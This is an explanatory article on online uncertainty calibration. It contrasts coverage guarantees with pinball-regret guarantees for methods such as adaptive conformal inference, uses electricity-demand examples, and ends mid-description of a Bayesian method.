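# Coverage guarantees and regret guarantees in online uncertainty calibration for safety-critical decisions

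## What does it mean to calibrate uncertainty online?

Online uncertainty calibration means adjusting a stated margin of error as outcomes come in. In each round, a system makes a forecast, gives a range that should contain the true value with some chosen frequency, sees the true value, and may then widen or narrow the next range. "Online" means that data arrive one at a time and that the system must commit to each range before it sees the outcome.

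Online uncertainty calibration draws on conformal prediction and online learning. Conformal prediction, which Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik first proposed in 1998, is a statistical method for putting ranges around the output of any predictive model. Online learning is the branch of computer science that studies repeated decisions made without assumptions about the data. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) lists medicine, robotics, finance and epidemiology among the areas where people need prediction ranges in sequence.

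Statisticians judge a method's ranges by coverage, meaning whether they contain the outcome as often as promised. Researchers in online learning use regret, which measures how far the accumulated loss exceeds that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The two tests are easy to confuse because both come with proofs that hold on any data.

### One round of forecasting

An electricity utility, for example, might forecast each day's peak demand and want a range that contains the actual peak on 90% of days. The target miss rate, α, is then 0.1, and the target coverage, 1−α, is 0.9. Each day t proceeds as follows.

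1. The utility feeds what it knows, Xₜ (the weather forecast, the day of the week), to its model and gets a point forecast, say 800 megawatts (MW).
2. It has a score, a function s(x, y) that measures how badly a possible outcome y fits the forecast. The simplest is the absolute error, so a peak of 830 MW would score 30.
3. It picks a threshold qₜ, the largest score an outcome may have and still belong to the range. Say it picks 50.
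4. The prediction set Cₜ is every outcome whose score is at most qₜ. Here that is the interval from 750 to 850 MW.
5. The actual peak Yₜ arrives. At 862 MW it scores 62, which is above 50, so the day is a miss. The miss indicator eₜ is 1 on such a day and 0 otherwise.
6. The utility adds the new score to its records and settles on a threshold for tomorrow.

When the score is the absolute error, the threshold is the half-width of the interval. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) studies this case. The method also works with other scores. If the outcome is a label, such as the species in a photograph, the score can be one minus the probability that the model gives to that label, and the prediction set is then a list of plausible species.

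Even ten possible labels give 1,024 possible prediction sets. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, stress that a score reduces this choice to one number, the threshold, because the sets are nested, meaning that raising the threshold can add outcomes but never remove them. Calibrating uncertainty online therefore means choosing a sequence of thresholds q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, each before its outcome is known.

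### Quantiles and the pinball loss

A natural way to choose the next threshold is to take a quantile of the past scores. The τ-quantile of a list is the smallest value v such that at least a fraction τ of the list lies at or below v. Suppose the utility has five scores of 10, 20, 40, 50 and 90 MW. The 70% quantile is 50 MW, because three of the five scores (60%) are at most 40 MW and four of the five (80%) are at most 50 MW. The 90% quantile is 90 MW, because the four scores below it make up only 80% of the list.

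There is a second route to the same number, and online learning depends on it. The pinball loss of a threshold q on a day with score S is

- (1−α)(S − q) if the threshold was too low (S > q),
- α(q − S) if it was high enough (S ≤ q).

With α at 0.1, each megawatt by which the threshold falls short costs 0.9, and each megawatt of unneeded width costs 0.1. Now take the five scores with a 70% target, so that α is 0.3, and add up the loss that each candidate threshold would have incurred over the five days:

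| Threshold (MW) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total pinball loss | 112 | 87 | 57 | 52 | 72 |

The total loss is lowest at 50, the 70% quantile. Between 40 and 50, raising the threshold by one megawatt adds 0.3 to the loss for each of the three scores below it and subtracts 0.7 for each of the two above, so the total changes by 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5. Between 50 and 90, four scores lie below the threshold and one lies above, so the same increase changes the total by 1.2 − 0.7 = +0.5.

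In general, for n scores, the slope of the total loss at q is the number of scores at or below q minus (1−α)n. The slope is negative while the threshold covers less than a 1−α share of the scores and positive once it covers more, so the total loss is smallest where the covered share reaches 1−α. If some threshold covers exactly that share, a range of thresholds minimises the loss, and the quantile is the smallest of them. On this list, with an 80% target, that range is 50 to 90, so the quantile is 50. Likewise, the (1−α)-quantile of a probability distribution minimises the expected pinball loss.

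### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses a quantile of past scores to give a guarantee about the next outcome, provided an assumption holds. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the procedure. The method fits the model on one part of the data and computes n scores on the other part, the calibration data. For a coverage target of 1−α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up. With 99 calibration days and a 90% target, that is the 90th smallest score.

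The proof comes from ranking the new day's score together with the 99 old ones, from smallest to largest. If nothing distinguishes the new day from the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th, ignoring ties. The outcome is inside the prediction set exactly when its score ranks 90th or lower, which has a 90 in 100 chance. The formula includes the "+1" because the new score is itself one of the hundred. With only eight calibration days, the formula calls for the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so only an unlimited range can guarantee 90% coverage.

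"In no way special" means, precisely, exchangeable. A sequence of random quantities is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution, so the order carries no information. The standard example is i.i.d. data, which are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d., since draws without replacement from a finite pool are exchangeable even though each depends on the ones before. If the data are exchangeable, so are the scores. According to *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023), the exchangeability of the scores allows a model's accuracy on the calibration sample to serve as evidence about future outcomes.

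The argument holds even if the model is bad. A bad model has large scores, which lead to a large threshold and wide ranges. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case where the scores are pure noise. The prediction set is then a useless random selection of outcomes, just large enough to contain the true one with the promised probability.

For electricity demand, though, the order of the scores usually carries information. Suppose households keep installing air conditioners through the summer and the model's errors grow. The latest score then tends to rank near the top, and coverage drops below 90%. In the worst case, each day's error is larger than all the errors before it. A utility that recomputes its split conformal threshold each morning from all past scores would then miss every day from the tenth onwards.

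### Three meanings of "90% coverage"

Split conformal prediction guarantees **marginal coverage**, which is coverage averaged over random draws of both the calibration data and the new outcome. If many utilities each had their own random set of 99 calibration days and forecast one new day, about 90% of their ranges would contain that day's outcome. Because the guarantee is an average, a utility whose calibration days were unusually calm can still have a range that is too narrow from then on.

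**Coverage at each moment** is the probability, given everything observed so far, that the next outcome falls inside the set. The unlucky utility would want to know this probability, which papers call training-conditional or instantaneous coverage. For i.i.d. data with no ties, the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives its exact distribution under split conformal prediction. With 99 calibration days and a 90% target, it is a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has mean 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. Two utilities that both follow the procedure correctly may therefore have coverage of 87% and 93%. With 999 calibration days, the standard deviation is a little under 0.01. Exchangeability alone is not enough for this result. No one can determine coverage at a given moment from the record, because each day supplies only one outcome, which is either in the range or out of it.

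Calibration can refer to **the observed frequency of misses over a long run**, which is the number of misses over T days divided by T. This frequency is meaningful whether or not anything random produced the data. Under exchangeability, it is also linked to probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if a conformal method adds each new outcome to its data before the next forecast, and no scores tie, the misses are statistically independent of one another. The observed coverage then tends to 1−α with probability one.

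A long-run coverage guarantee asks for control of that frequency without exchangeability or any other assumption about how the data arise. It is a bound on the distance between the observed miss rate and α that holds on every data sequence and shrinks as T grows. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, write it as

|(e₁ + … + e_T)/T − α| ≤ κ T^(−β) for all T ≥ 1,

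where κ is a constant and β, between 0 and 1, sets how tight the bound is. Take κ = 1 and 10,000 days, on which a 10% miss rate means 1,000 misses. With β at ½ the count may lie anywhere from 900 to 1,100. With β at 1 it must lie between 999 and 1,001. That any method can meet such a bound on every sequence is not obvious. Gibbs and Candès showed in 2021, with their adaptive conformal inference (ACI), that it is possible.

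A method can meet its long-run coverage target without having the right coverage at any single moment. Suppose the utility aims for 90% coverage and announces "any value at all" on nine days out of ten and the empty set on the tenth. It will miss on exactly 10% of days, whatever the data, but the sets give its engineers no information. Coverage at each moment is either 1 or 0, never 0.9. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) uses sets of this kind to distinguish the gap between average coverage and its target from the average of the daily gaps. In this example, the first is zero and the second is 0.18 (nine days off by 0.1 and one day off by 0.9). A long-run coverage guarantee is therefore useful only if there is also some reason to think the sets are sensible.

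### Pinball regret

Regret supplies a different standard. Let the utility play thresholds q₁ to q_T and meet scores S₁ to S_T. Its pinball regret is

[total pinball loss of q₁, …, q_T] − [total pinball loss of the best single threshold, chosen after seeing all T scores].

By the slope argument above, the best fixed threshold is the (1−α)-quantile of all T scores. In the five-day example with a 70% target, a utility that played 40 MW every day would have a total loss of 57. The best fixed threshold has a loss of 52, so the utility's regret would be 5. Regret can also be negative, because the utility can change its threshold each day while the benchmark stays fixed. A utility that matched each day's score exactly would have zero loss and a regret of −52.

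A regret guarantee is an upper bound on this difference that holds on every sequence and grows more slowly than T, so the average excess loss per day is at most zero in the limit. Ramalingam and colleagues use the standard term, "no regret", for a sequence of thresholds whose average loss is no larger than that of the best fixed threshold.

Pinball loss, unlike the miss count, depends on how far a peak falls outside the range. A peak 1 MW outside the range and a peak 400 MW outside it each count as one miss, but the second incurs 400 times the pinball loss. Pinball loss also depends on the width of the range, so the utility that alternates between "any value" and the empty set has a perfect miss frequency but unlimited pinball loss on the "any value" days.

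### "Deterministic" and "average-case"

Discussions of these guarantees often set coverage against regret as "deterministic" against "average-case". The labels are only half right.

A deterministic guarantee holds on each individual sequence, with no exceptions of small probability. Long-run coverage guarantees are of this kind, and probability does not enter into them. They hold even on an adversarial sequence, in which an opponent may choose each day's outcome in response to everything the method has done so far. But pinball regret bounds hold on every sequence as well. In the usual sense of "average-case", performance averaged over random inputs, they are not average-case results at all. (Some methods in both families make random choices of their own. Their bounds may then be averages over the method's coin flips, though still not over the data.)

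A regret bound constrains average performance, because it applies to a loss totalled over many rounds. The total can be small even if a few days are very bad, and the bound doesn't indicate when those days will occur. The miss rate has the same weakness. Thirty-six misses in a year meet a 10% target whether they are spread across the year or fall on consecutive days of a heatwave.

The cumulative coverage gap measures how far coverage at each moment is from the target. It takes the distance between each day's coverage and 1−α, averages that distance over the possible histories, and adds up the days. Liang and colleagues call this quantity "regret", although it involves neither a loss function nor a best choice in hindsight. Because it is an expectation, it means little without a probability distribution behind the data. If the outcomes are fixed, non-random numbers, a method that makes no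 random choices has coverage of either 1 or 0 on any given day. With a 90% target, its gap is then at least 0.1 every day, no matter how well it chooses its thresholds.

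## How can coverage be guaranteed on every data sequence?

Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee that the next range will contain the outcome, because an opponent who can work out the range in advance can always choose a value outside it. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, note that only an infinite range would be safe. A method can meet a weaker guarantee, on the frequency of misses over a long run, by widening its ranges after too many misses until enough successes have made up for them. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, turned this idea into ACI, with a proof only a few lines long.

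### The update rule

In its threshold form, ACI consists of one line:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(eₜ − α).

Here eₜ is the miss indicator and η is the positive step size. A miss raises the threshold by η(1−α), and a success lowers it by ηα. When α is 0.1, the upward step is nine times as large as the downward one, so nine successes offset one miss.

Suppose the electricity utility's forecast error can never exceed 200 MW. If the scores are measured as fractions of that maximum, they lie between 0 and B = 1, and a step size of 0.05 amounts to 10 MW. Each miss widens tomorrow's range by 9 MW on either side, and each success narrows it by 1 MW on either side. If the half-width is 50 MW and the peak lands 62 MW from the forecast, tomorrow's half-width is 59 MW. It would be the same if the peak had landed 180 MW away, because the adjustment doesn't depend on the size of the miss.

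The rule is also online gradient descent, a standard online learning algorithm, applied to the pinball loss. The slope of this loss at the current threshold is −(1−α) after a miss and α after a success, so ACI moves the threshold downhill by η times the slope. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani call the threshold form the "quantile tracker".

Gibbs and Candès originally adjusted a different quantity, the miss rate αₜ that they fed into an otherwise unchanged split conformal procedure. After a miss, αₜ falls and the procedure picks a higher quantile. Because αₜ is on a scale from 0 to 1 whatever the scores are, this version needs no limit on the scores. However, αₜ can drift below 0, which makes the prediction range unlimited, or above 1, which makes it empty.

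### Why the misses even out

The proof of the guarantee has two steps. The threshold starts between 0 and B. It rises only after a miss, which requires a score above the threshold, so the threshold must have been below B before rising and can never exceed B + (1−α)η. It falls only after a success, which requires a score at or below the threshold, so the threshold must have been at least 0 before falling and can never drop below −αη. The threshold therefore always stays in an interval of length B + η.

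Now add up the updates from round 1 to round T. The intermediate thresholds cancel, which leaves

q(T+1) − q(1) = η × [(e₁ + … + e_T) − αT].

The bracket is the number of misses minus the number that the target allows. Call it the excess. The excess equals the distance the threshold has travelled divided by η, and that distance is at most B + η. So the excess, whether positive or negative, is never larger in size than

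(B + η)/η.

Dividing by T bounds the long-run coverage error, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The argument assumes only that the scores lie between 0 and B, so the guarantee holds without a probability model and regardless of forecast quality. The utility can run the rule without knowing B.

The same sum shows that the threshold at any time equals its starting value plus η times the excess, so it is a running tally of misses. Two utilities with the same starting threshold and the same number of misses after a year have the same threshold, even if one had errors twice as large.

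### What the bound allows

With B = 1 and η = 0.05, the bound is 1.05/0.05 = 21 misses. For a 10% target miss rate, it has these consequences:

| Rounds | Misses at the target rate | Misses the bound allows | Largest gap in the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 to 31 | 21 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 79 to 121 | 2.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 979 to 1,021 | 0.21 points |

The bound is nearly uninformative after 100 rounds, since a method could miss three times as often as it should and still satisfy it. It is useful after 1,000 rounds, but a utility that forecasts once a day would take almost three years to reach that point.

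Misses can also fall on consecutive days. Suppose the utility starts with the widest useful half-width, 200 MW, and the forecast is perfect for 200 days. Each success narrows the half-width by 1 MW, so it falls to zero. Then a heatwave makes the error 200 MW every day. Each miss adds 9 MW. After 22 misses the half-width is 198 MW, still too small, so the utility misses a 23rd time before its ranges are wide enough. It has missed on 10.3% of the 223 days, almost exactly on target, but every miss fell in the heatwave.

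A larger step shortens such runs and tightens the bound, but it also makes the ranges vary more from round to round. Gibbs and Candès analysed this trade-off for data whose distribution changes according to a hidden random process. In their bound on the coverage error at each moment, the best step size is proportional to the square root of the typical change per round in the ideal setting, so faster drift calls for larger steps. Their experiments used a step of 0.005 on the miss-rate scale, for which their worst-case bound is 181 excess misses, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds. They also argue that the bound can't be much improved for the earliest rounds without some assumption about how good the starting value is.

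Observed performance was far better than this. In one test, Gibbs and Candès replayed the night of the 2020 US presidential election, when *The Washington Post* used conformal methods to predict vote totals by county. They ordered about 3,000 counties by time zone, from east to west, and randomly within each zone. Coverage from a method with a fixed miss rate fell well below its 90% target whenever the count reached a new time zone. ACI's coverage stayed near 90% throughout, fluctuating about as much as it would if each prediction had an independent 10% chance of missing.

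Their other test, on the volatility of 12 stocks, also favoured ACI, but the result depended on the choice of score. When they divided each forecast error by the predicted volatility, coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%. When they used the raw error, coverage varied much more. The long-run guarantee is the same for both scores, so they could not have predicted this difference from it.

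### Shrinking the steps

With a fixed step size η, the threshold never settles. Gui and colleagues observe that every round moves it by at least η times the smaller of α and 1−α, so coverage at each moment keeps fluctuating even when the data are i.i.d. In their paper on decaying step sizes, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with a fixed step, coverage at each moment is exactly 0 infinitely often and exactly 1 infinitely often if the data are i.i.d., the model no longer changes and the target is a rational number.

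The argument for coverage of 1 uses the run of 23 misses. An endless i.i.d. sequence eventually contains a run of 23 unusually high scores. During that run, either the threshold is already above nearly all possible scores, or the method misses 23 times in a row and the threshold reaches B. A similar argument with low scores gives coverage of 0.

Their remedy is to let the step size ηₜ shrink over time. The guarantee survives in a weaker form, with a gap in the miss rate of at most

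(B + η₁)/(η_T × T).

The updates no longer cancel directly, because each has its own step size. Dividing each update by its step gives eₜ − α = (q(t+1) − q(t))/ηₜ, so the excess is a sum of threshold moves with weights 1/ηₜ. These weights grow as the steps shrink, so each weight is a sum of nonnegative increments, one for each round up to t. The increment added in round r multiplies all the moves from round r onwards, and those moves add up to q(T+1) − q(r), which is at most B + η₁ in size. The increments add up to 1/η_T, so the excess is at most (B + η₁)/η_T.

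For a step size of t^(−0.6) and B = 1, the gap is at most 2/T^0.4. This bound is 12.6 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 5 after 10,000, compared with 2.1 and 0.21 for the fixed step of 0.05. Although the bound is looser, the threshold now converges on i.i.d. data to the true (1−α)-quantile of the scores, provided that this quantile is unique. If the scores also have a continuous distribution, coverage at each moment converges to 1−α. Convergence requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that the threshold can move as far as necessary, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise dies out.

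Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the two kinds of step on electricity demand in New South Wales and on 45,000 photographs in shuffled order. Long-run coverage was indistinguishable. Coverage at each moment, estimated from held-out data, stayed close to 90% with shrinking steps but oscillated with the fixed step. Yet the fixed step looked better over windows of 1,000 rounds, where its observed coverage stayed closer to 90%. They attribute this to "overcorrecting". Even ideal ranges can miss a few times in a row by chance, and the fixed-step method then produces a range so wide that it is certain to succeed. These certain successes offset the misses and keep the recent average steady, even though the individual ranges vary widely.

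Shrinking steps make the method slow to react to drift. After 10,000 rounds the step t^(−0.6) is about 0.004, so raising the threshold by a given amount takes more than ten times as many misses as with a step of 0.05. A more general version of the theorem lets the user enlarge the step when the data seem to have changed. The bound grows with the number of these resets, so the guarantee holds as long as they are rare enough.

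### The threshold as a controller

Engineers often regulate machines with a PID controller, which responds to the present error (proportional, P), the accumulated error (integral, I) and the expected change in the error (derivative, D). Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani built an online conformal method in this form. ACI's threshold already responds to accumulated error, since it equals the starting value plus η times the excess. This response is linear, and they show that many nonlinear responses also guarantee coverage.

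The curve must saturate. Once the excess reaches some limit, the threshold must be high enough that the next outcome is certain to be in the set, and once the excess falls to the negative of that limit, low enough that the next outcome is certain to be a miss. The limit may grow with time, but only more slowly than the number of rounds.

The guarantee follows by induction. If the excess is above the limit, the next round must be a success, so the excess falls by α. If it is at or below the limit, a miss raises it by only 1−α. The excess therefore never exceeds the limit by more than 1, and the same reasoning applies on the negative side. For ACI started at zero, the limit is B/η, which is 20 in the example, so the bound is 21.

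In their experiments, the curve is a tangent function. It is nearly flat when the excess is small, so a few misses barely change the range. The threshold becomes infinite at a finite excess, so this version needs no upper limit on the scores.

The derivative part is a "scorecaster", a second model that predicts the next score. The threshold is the scorecaster's prediction plus the response to the excess. The guarantee holds for any scorecaster, even an inaccurate one, because subtracting the prediction from both the score and the threshold leaves a problem of the same form.

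A good scorecaster can make a large difference. Official forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, made four weeks ahead with 80% ranges, missed in eight of ten weeks during one stretch of the winter of 2020–21. The PID version missed in three. Its scorecaster used data from all 50 states, many of which had the winter wave at about the same time. A long-run bound puts no useful limit on the misses in a ten-week stretch, so the improvement came from the extra information rather than the guarantee. Where the scores have no predictable pattern, a scorecaster only adds noise, and in some reported cases it made the ranges worse.

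### Risks other than a miss

A miss is sometimes too crude a measure of failure. If a system lists the objects in a photograph, leaving out one object of ten is not as bad as leaving out nine. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, replace the miss indicator with a loss that can take intermediate values, such as the share of true labels that the list omits. Their update is

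θ(t+1) = θ(t) + γ(lossₜ − r),

where θ is a parameter that controls the size of the set, γ is the step size and r is the average loss that the user is willing to accept.

The summing argument also applies here. The average loss differs from r by the net change in θ divided by γT, so it is enough to keep θ bounded. To ensure this, Feldman and colleagues assume that the loss is bounded, that a large enough θ gives the set of all outcomes, with a loss below r, and that a small enough θ gives the empty set, with a loss above r. The average loss then approaches r at a rate of 1/T on every data sequence.

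Feldman and colleagues applied the method to a camera system that estimates the distance to every point in a road scene. The loss was the share of pixels whose true distance fell outside the stated interval, and the target was 20%. Average coverage was 80.00%, but the intervals were 18 metres wide on average, which is a lot of uncertainty for a braking decision. Coverage was also weaker at the centre of the image, where it fell below 60% in more than 19% of the frames. They therefore extended the method to control several risks at once, so that a user can set a separate limit on how often coverage at the centre falls too low.

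*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) extends the argument beyond prediction sets to any procedure in which the average slope of the losses, taken at the points played, tends to zero. With pinball loss, this means that the miss rate approaches α. With squared error, the slopes are the forecast errors, so the forecasts have no bias in the long run. Online gradient descent with a constant step meets this condition whenever the quantity it adjusts stays bounded or grows slowly enough.

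This wider view also helps smooth thresholds that jump around. Romano, Zaffran and Tibshirani (2026), in *Momentum Smooths the Path to Gradient Equilibrium*, move the threshold according to a running average of past slopes instead of the latest slope alone. Each miss still has the same total effect, but spread over later rounds, so the 1/T rate still holds. In their illustration, this method gave a much smoother path than gradient descent with the same step size, with almost the same coverage error. Cutting gradient descent's step size to a fifth also smoothed the path, but coverage converged more slowly.

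### Meaningless sets and overshooting

*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the earlier example of a utility that alternates between "any value at all" and the empty set, and describes the trick as "cheating". The excess is always less than one miss, so by this measure the trick beats ACI, whose bound is 21.

Bastani and colleagues respond with a stricter standard. They group the rounds by the threshold the method used and require coverage close to 1−α within each group. The alternating sets fail this test, since coverage is 100% on the days with unlimited ranges and 0% on the others. Their algorithm, MultiValid Prediction (MVP), meets the standard even on adversarial sequences, and its coverage error in a group of n rounds shrinks roughly like 1/√n.

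ACI itself produces alternating sets if the step is large enough. Take B = 1, α = 0.1 and η = 10, and start the threshold at 0. Any positive score is a miss, which raises the threshold to 9. Over the next nine days the threshold falls from 9 to 1 in steps of 1, so the set contains every possible outcome. It then returns to 0 and the cycle repeats. The bound for this step size is 11/10, or 1.1 misses, which is far better than 21.

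In *The Benefit of Being Bayesian in Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Lu and Yang (2024) argue against coverage frequency as a measure of performance and would judge methods by regret alone. Their case centres on "overshooting", which they blame for the steady fall in ACI's coverage error as η grows. At a 90% target, a method needs nine successes to offset each miss, and it can secure them by making its sets enormous. They write that ensuring this "does not have much to do with the observed data".

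Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani ran ACI on Amazon's share price with steps of 0.005 and 0.1. The larger step gave very tight coverage but often produced infinite ranges. The threshold form with a larger step also gave tight coverage, with much milder corrections.

The objection shows that η should not be chosen by minimising the bound, and that methods should not be ranked by their long-run coverage error. It is weaker against a method with a moderate step size. In Zhang and colleagues' own test on the share price of chip maker AMD, ACI covered 90.1% of outcomes against a 90% target. Its total pinball loss was almost the same as that of their Bayesian method, which is designed for low regret. So a sensible score and step size can keep ACI from producing meaningless sets.

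### Ranges that cross

Many users want several ranges at once, for example an 80% range for routine planning and a 90% range for emergency reserves. Zhang and colleagues point out that running a separate copy of ACI for each level can put the 90% range inside the 80% range, which is incoherent because a range can't be more likely to contain the outcome than a wider range around it.

This can happen in one day. With a step of 10 MW, the 80% version adds 8 MW after a miss and subtracts 2 MW after a success, while the 90% version adds 9 MW and subtracts 1 MW. Suppose the half-widths are 100 MW for the 80% range and 104 MW for the 90% range, and the error is 102 MW. The 80% range misses, so its half-width grows to 108 MW, while the 90% range succeeds and its half-width shrinks to 103 MW.

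Zhang and colleagues showed that thresholds for different levels can cross even when the data aren't difficult. They drew scores independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, started each copy of online gradient descent at exactly the right threshold, and shrank the steps in proportion to 1/√t. The thresholds still crossed, and so did those of MVP. The experiment used a single random sequence, so it doesn't show how often crossings occur. Their own method reads every threshold from one estimated distribution, so its thresholds cannot cross.

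Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) found in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* that, on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, at least two separate trackers crossed in 87% of time steps on average. Those forecasts had 23 levels, though, which create far more opportunities for a crossing than two levels do.

Ding and colleagues prove that fixing crossed thresholds by sorting them before showing them to the user can destroy the coverage guarantee, because each tracker counts the misses of its own threshold while the user sees a different one. Their method, the multi-level quantile tracker (MultiQT), keeps a hidden set of thresholds that may cross and shows the user the closest ordered set. It then updates the hidden thresholds according to whether the displayed ones missed.

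In the example, the hidden half-widths are 108 and 103 MW, so MultiQT would display 105.5 MW for both levels. If the outcome falls inside the interval, the hidden values drop to 106 and 102. If it falls outside, they rise to 116 and 112. Either way, the gap shrinks from 5 MW to 4, and after a few more days the crossing is gone. The summing argument still works because the hidden thresholds are still a tally of the misses that users saw. In the general proof, the error shrinks like 1/√T instead of 1/T, but the 1/T rate returns when all the levels are built around a single point forecast.

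Ding and colleagues tested MultiQT on 15 teams' forecasts for all 50 US states. Averaged over the states, calibration improved for every team, and pinball loss stayed about the same or fell slightly. Crossing therefore results from running separate trackers, and users can avoid it without giving up guaranteed coverage.

### What an auditor can check

The main argument for a long-run coverage guarantee is that it requires few assumptions. Split conformal prediction assumes exchangeable data, and past data cannot establish that future data will resemble them. ACI's bound requires only that the scores are bounded and that the outcome of every round is observed. It therefore still applies after a change in the weather, a fault in the forecasting model or deliberate manipulation of the data.

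Anyone with the list of ranges and outcomes can also verify the result by counting the misses, although they can't determine coverage at each moment from the list. With a fixed step η, even the list is unnecessary, because the number of misses above the target equals the change in the threshold divided by η. If the utility's half-width started at 50 MW and is now 80 MW, and the step is 10 MW, there have been exactly three more misses than the target allows. The alternating sets would also pass a check based only on this count, so an auditor needs to see the widths of the ranges as well.

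## What does a regret guarantee promise, and how is it obtained?

A bound on pinball regret guarantees that the thresholds chosen over a whole record have a total pinball loss not much higher than that of the best single threshold. It rules out alternating between the set of all values and the empty set, which a bound on the number of misses allows. ACI has both a regret bound and a coverage bound, but no single step size minimizes both.

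### The regret of gradient descent

As gradient descent on the pinball loss, ACI has the update q(t+1) = qₜ − ηgₜ, where gₜ is the slope of the loss at day t's threshold (−(1−α) after a miss, α after a success). The regret proof tracks the squared distance from the threshold to any fixed alternative u:

(q(t+1) − u)² = (qₜ − u)² − 2ηgₜ(qₜ − u) + η²gₜ².

The pinball loss is convex, meaning that its graph never falls below its tangent lines. On day t, the threshold played therefore costs at most gₜ(qₜ − u) more than u. By the equation above, that amount equals the day's drop in squared distance divided by 2η, plus ηgₜ²/2. When the days are added up, the intermediate distances cancel, just as the intermediate thresholds did in the coverage proof. This leaves

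regret ≤ (q₁ − u)²/(2η) + (η/2)(g₁² + … + g_T²).

If the scores and the starting threshold lie between 0 and 1, the squared distance is at most 1, and so is every squared slope. Hence

regret ≤ 1/(2η) + ηT/2.

The term 1/(2η) accounts for a bad starting point, which small steps take a long time to correct. The term ηT/2 accounts for the steps that continue even after the estimate reaches a good value. The two terms are equal when η = 1/√T, which makes the bound √T. Over 10,000 days, this gives a step size of 0.01 and a regret of at most 100, or an average of at most 0.01 per day. On the utility's scale, where 1 stands for 200 MW, that average is 2 MW of pinball loss per day.

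### One step size, two bounds

Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, give ACI's coverage and regret bounds side by side. For 10,000 rounds and scores between 0 and 1, the bounds are:

| Step size η | Largest gap in the miss rate | Regret bound | Sharper regret bound for α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 points | 505 | 501 |
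| 0.01 | 1.01 points | 100 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 points | 505 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.02 points | 5,000 | 451 |

The last column accounts for the squared slope being 0.81 after a miss and 0.01 after a success. ACI's coverage guarantee keeps misses near 10% of rounds, so the squared slopes average about 0.09 instead of 1. For comparison, a utility that always chose the widest useful threshold would have a regret of at most 0.1 per round, or 1,000 in total.

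The coverage bound keeps improving as the step grows, but at η = 1 the thresholds are useless. Suppose the utility's forecast is off by exactly 100 MW every day. A constant half-width of 100 MW would have zero loss. With η = 1, a step of 200 MW, ACI eventually sets the half-width to 80 MW and misses. The half-width then jumps to 260 MW, which is more than the largest possible error, and shrinks by 20 MW a day until it reaches 80 MW and misses again. Coverage is exactly 90%, but the regret averages 9 MW per day. After 10,000 days that is 450 in the table's units, almost exactly the sharper bound.

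For step sizes between 0.01 and 0.1, though, the conflict is mild. As η rises across that range, the coverage bound tightens about ninefold, while the sharper regret bound falls from a little above 50 to about 30 near η = 0.03, then rises back to a little above 50. A utility with a 10% target can therefore use a larger step than 1/√T without weakening the regret guarantee much.

The best step also depends on T, which a utility may not know in advance. If the step η stays fixed as T grows, regret can grow in proportion to T. For example, with errors of exactly 100 MW and a step of 0.01, ACI's regret grows by about 0.09 MW per day indefinitely. Steps of 1/√t keep regret on the order of √T for every T. The coverage bound for shrinking steps allows a gap of 2/√T, which is 2 percentage points after 10,000 rounds.

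### Why following the past quantile can fail

Since the benchmark is the quantile of all the scores, the obvious method is to play the quantile of the scores so far. Researchers in online learning call this "follow the leader", because it always plays the fixed choice with the lowest loss to date. It works well on i.i.d. data, but on other data its regret can grow in proportion to T.

Suppose the target is 50%, the threshold is the median of past errors, and the utility's error alternates between 200 MW and 0, starting with 200 MW. After an odd number of days, the record contains more 200s than 0s, so the median is 200 MW, and the next error is 0. After an even number of days, the two are equally common, so the median (the smallest value that covers half the record) is 0, and the next error is 200 MW. The threshold is therefore wrong by 200 MW every day, which gives a daily pinball loss of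 100 MW. Any fixed half-width from 0 to 200 MW would have an average daily loss of 50 MW, so the regret is 50 MW per day, however long the record. The miss rate still matches the 50% target exactly, so counting misses would not reveal the problem.

Zhang, Lu and Yang ran this test with scores of 0 and 1. At a 50% target, follow the leader had linear regret, while gradient descent with steps of 1/√t did not. Follow the leader has this problem when the share of low scores matches the target coverage. At a 90% target, a repeating pattern of one 200 MW error followed by nine perfect forecasts also gives it linear regret, and its regret grows by 18 MW per day.

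The threshold that minimizes the total loss can jump because the total loss has a flat stretch. When half the past scores are 0 and half are 1, every threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same total loss, so a single new score can move the minimum from one end to the other. Curving the loss slightly prevents these jumps.

### Mixing in a prior

The Bayesian method of Zhang, Lu and Yang adds this curvature through a prior, a probability distribution over possible scores that the user picks before seeing any data. If R is the largest possible score, the standard choice is the uniform distribution between 0 and R. Each round has four steps:

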